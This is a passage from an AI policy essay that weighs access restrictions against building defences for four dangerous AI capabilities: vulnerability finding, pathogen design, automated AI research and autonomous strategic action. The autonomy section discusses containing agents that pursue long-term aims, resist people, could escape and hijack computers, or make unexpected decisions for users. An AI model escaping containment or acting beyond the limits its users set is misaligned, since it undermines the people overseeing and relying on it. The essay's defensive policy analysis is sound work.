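The companies have taken some steps in this direction. Since June, OpenAI has let vetted security companies build GPT-5.5 into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This could bring the model to hospitals that would never apply for access themselves. In October, Anthropic started sending engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport. The company admits that such infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical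 infrastructure* (2026).

### Dividing the effort among four capabilities

The best mix of denial and resilience varies by capability. Denying attackers a capability for another month shortens people's exposure as much as finishing the defences a month sooner, so a government should fund whichever costs less.

How much to spend on reducing exposure depends on the harm. Suppose a hacking model would cause 50 extra attacks on hospitals a year, costing $10 million each, and a pathogen model would create a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion. Cutting exposure by one month would be worth about $42 million for the hacking model and $8.3 billion for the pathogen model. These numbers are invented, but a difference of this size could justify restrictions on pathogen models that would be excessive for hacking models.

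The table gives a rough judgement for each capability.

| Capability | How long denial can last | How fast defence can adapt | How bad one failure is | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Months | Weeks for large software companies, years for hospitals | Usually recoverable | Short delay, wide access for defenders, mostly resilience |
| Designing pathogens | Perhaps a few years, if controls on materials help | Years | Possibly millions of deaths | Strict denial while defences are under construction |
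| Automating AI research | Years against small groups, months against a large state | Unknown | Possibly irreversible | Chip controls, weight security, and limits that also bind the leader |
| Autonomous strategic action | As long as developers can contain it | Unknown | Possibly irreversible | Containment, plus resilience against weaker agents |

**Finding software flaws.** Extra denial has serious drawbacks here, because any one developer can end it and thousands of defenders need the same capability. Some defences are cheap. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which a hospital can fix without a frontier model. It also cites a British government finding from March 2026 that AI attackers tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, though that may not last.

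**Designing pathogens.** Far fewer defenders need this capability, since a hospital doesn't have to design viruses to treat patients. A short access list is also much safer. If each user has a 0.1% yearly chance of misusing the model, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is 63% with 1,000 users but only 2% with 20. A developer can tolerate an occasional misuse of a hacking model, because it can close the account and the victim can usually recover, but it can't undo a pandemic.

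Developers should therefore keep the weights of such models private, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Toner is probably right that this can't last, so air filters and vaccines need funding at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan add that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They propose tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls. These measures are also a form of denial, and they still work after a model has leaked.

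**Automating AI research.** Denying small groups this capability works for longer than denying them others, because an automated researcher needs a lot of compute for its experiments. A gang with ten chips would gain little from one. But a large state may be only months behind, and patching hospital software does not protect against a rival's faster AI progress. The nearest thing to a defence is learning to align very capable AI, and nobody knows how long that will take.

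A leading state that automates its research while denying others the same ability invites the sabotage that MAIM threatens, so the limits have to bind it as well. They may also have to apply early. Hendrycks and Khoja write that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, but the critic David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. If it happened that fast, inspectors who waited for full automation would be too late, so the threshold should be an earlier stage, when people still check most of the work.

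**Autonomous strategic action** means pursuing a long-term aim for months without human direction, gathering money, computers and allies, and adapting when people resist. Developers can't easily remove this ability by filtering the training data, because it comes from general skill at planning and long tasks. Vetting users doesn't solve the problem either, since the attacker may be the model itself.

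The remaining option is containment. *Sovereign by necessity?* blames the Hugging Face break-in on the people who removed the models' safeguards and failed to isolate them, and argues that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines. The argument is persuasive for the agents of 2026, but less so for a system that can plan better than the people containing it.

Less capable agents have already spread. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf and advises setting explicit limits. Organisations can restrict what an agent may spend and which systems it can reach. Ordinary patching also helps, because it leaves fewer computers for an escaped agent to hijack.

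### How the mix can fail

Denial can make resilience look unnecessary. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. Too few elderly people got vaccinated in that time, the vaccines were weaker than Western ones, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. A government that overestimates how reliable denial is could similarly waste the time it has to build resilience.

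One remedy is to start a funded defence programme, with deadlines, on the same day as each restriction. Governments could also have trusted teams use the restricted model to run test attacks on hospital networks. These tests may show that a hospital able to withstand today's criminals would not withstand the attacks they could launch by next spring.

Some defences never get enough money. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that security companies have little reason to build products for hospitals and utilities, because that market is small and fragmented. The US health research agency ARPA-H is investing over $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. That is less than $7,000 for each of the roughly 6,000 American hospitals, though developers need to build each tool only once.

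Access to a model doesn't fill this gap. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that trusted access must come with quick decisions about which flaws matter most and an effective way to repair them. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July.

Access lists also leave defenders out. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology companies, while federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved. AI companies lack the government's classified knowledge of who is planning to attack whom, so they may give access to the wrong defenders.

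Foreign defenders, such as the French hospital in Guadeloupe, have the least security, as the June order showed. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises countries without leading AI developers to negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Relying on that reserve gives America's allies a reason to oppose any delay to open releases. If the United States wants their support for a delay, it will probably have to offer access that it can't withdraw at will.
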